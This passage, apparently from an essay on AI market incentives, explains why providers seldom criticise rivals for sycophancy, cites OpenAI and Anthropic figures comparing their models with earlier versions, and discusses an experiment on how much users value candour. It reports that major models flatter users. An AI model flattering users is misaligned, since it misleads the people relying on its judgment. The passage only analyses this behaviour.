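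The chatbot rankings fit this account, because Cohere's researchers helped expose larger companies' private testing and Cohere stood to gain from stricter rules. Flattery is different because every major provider's models flatter users to some extent, so a company that attacks a rival for it invites the same test of its own product.

Companies see some value in a reputation for candour. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures showing that their newer models are less sycophantic. But those figures compare each company's models with its own earlier ones, so they don't help a buyer choose between the two.

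Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some idea of how strongly customers might respond to less flattery. Participants tended to ask for AI help with decisions where they later found it useful, and weekly AI users were no more easily pushed towards their initial leaning than other participants. Both results suggest that buyers pay some attention to quality. But in the earlier comparison of chatbots, getting the newer model mattered more to participants than getting less flattery. A company with a limited budget would therefore have more reason to improve its model than to reduce flattery.
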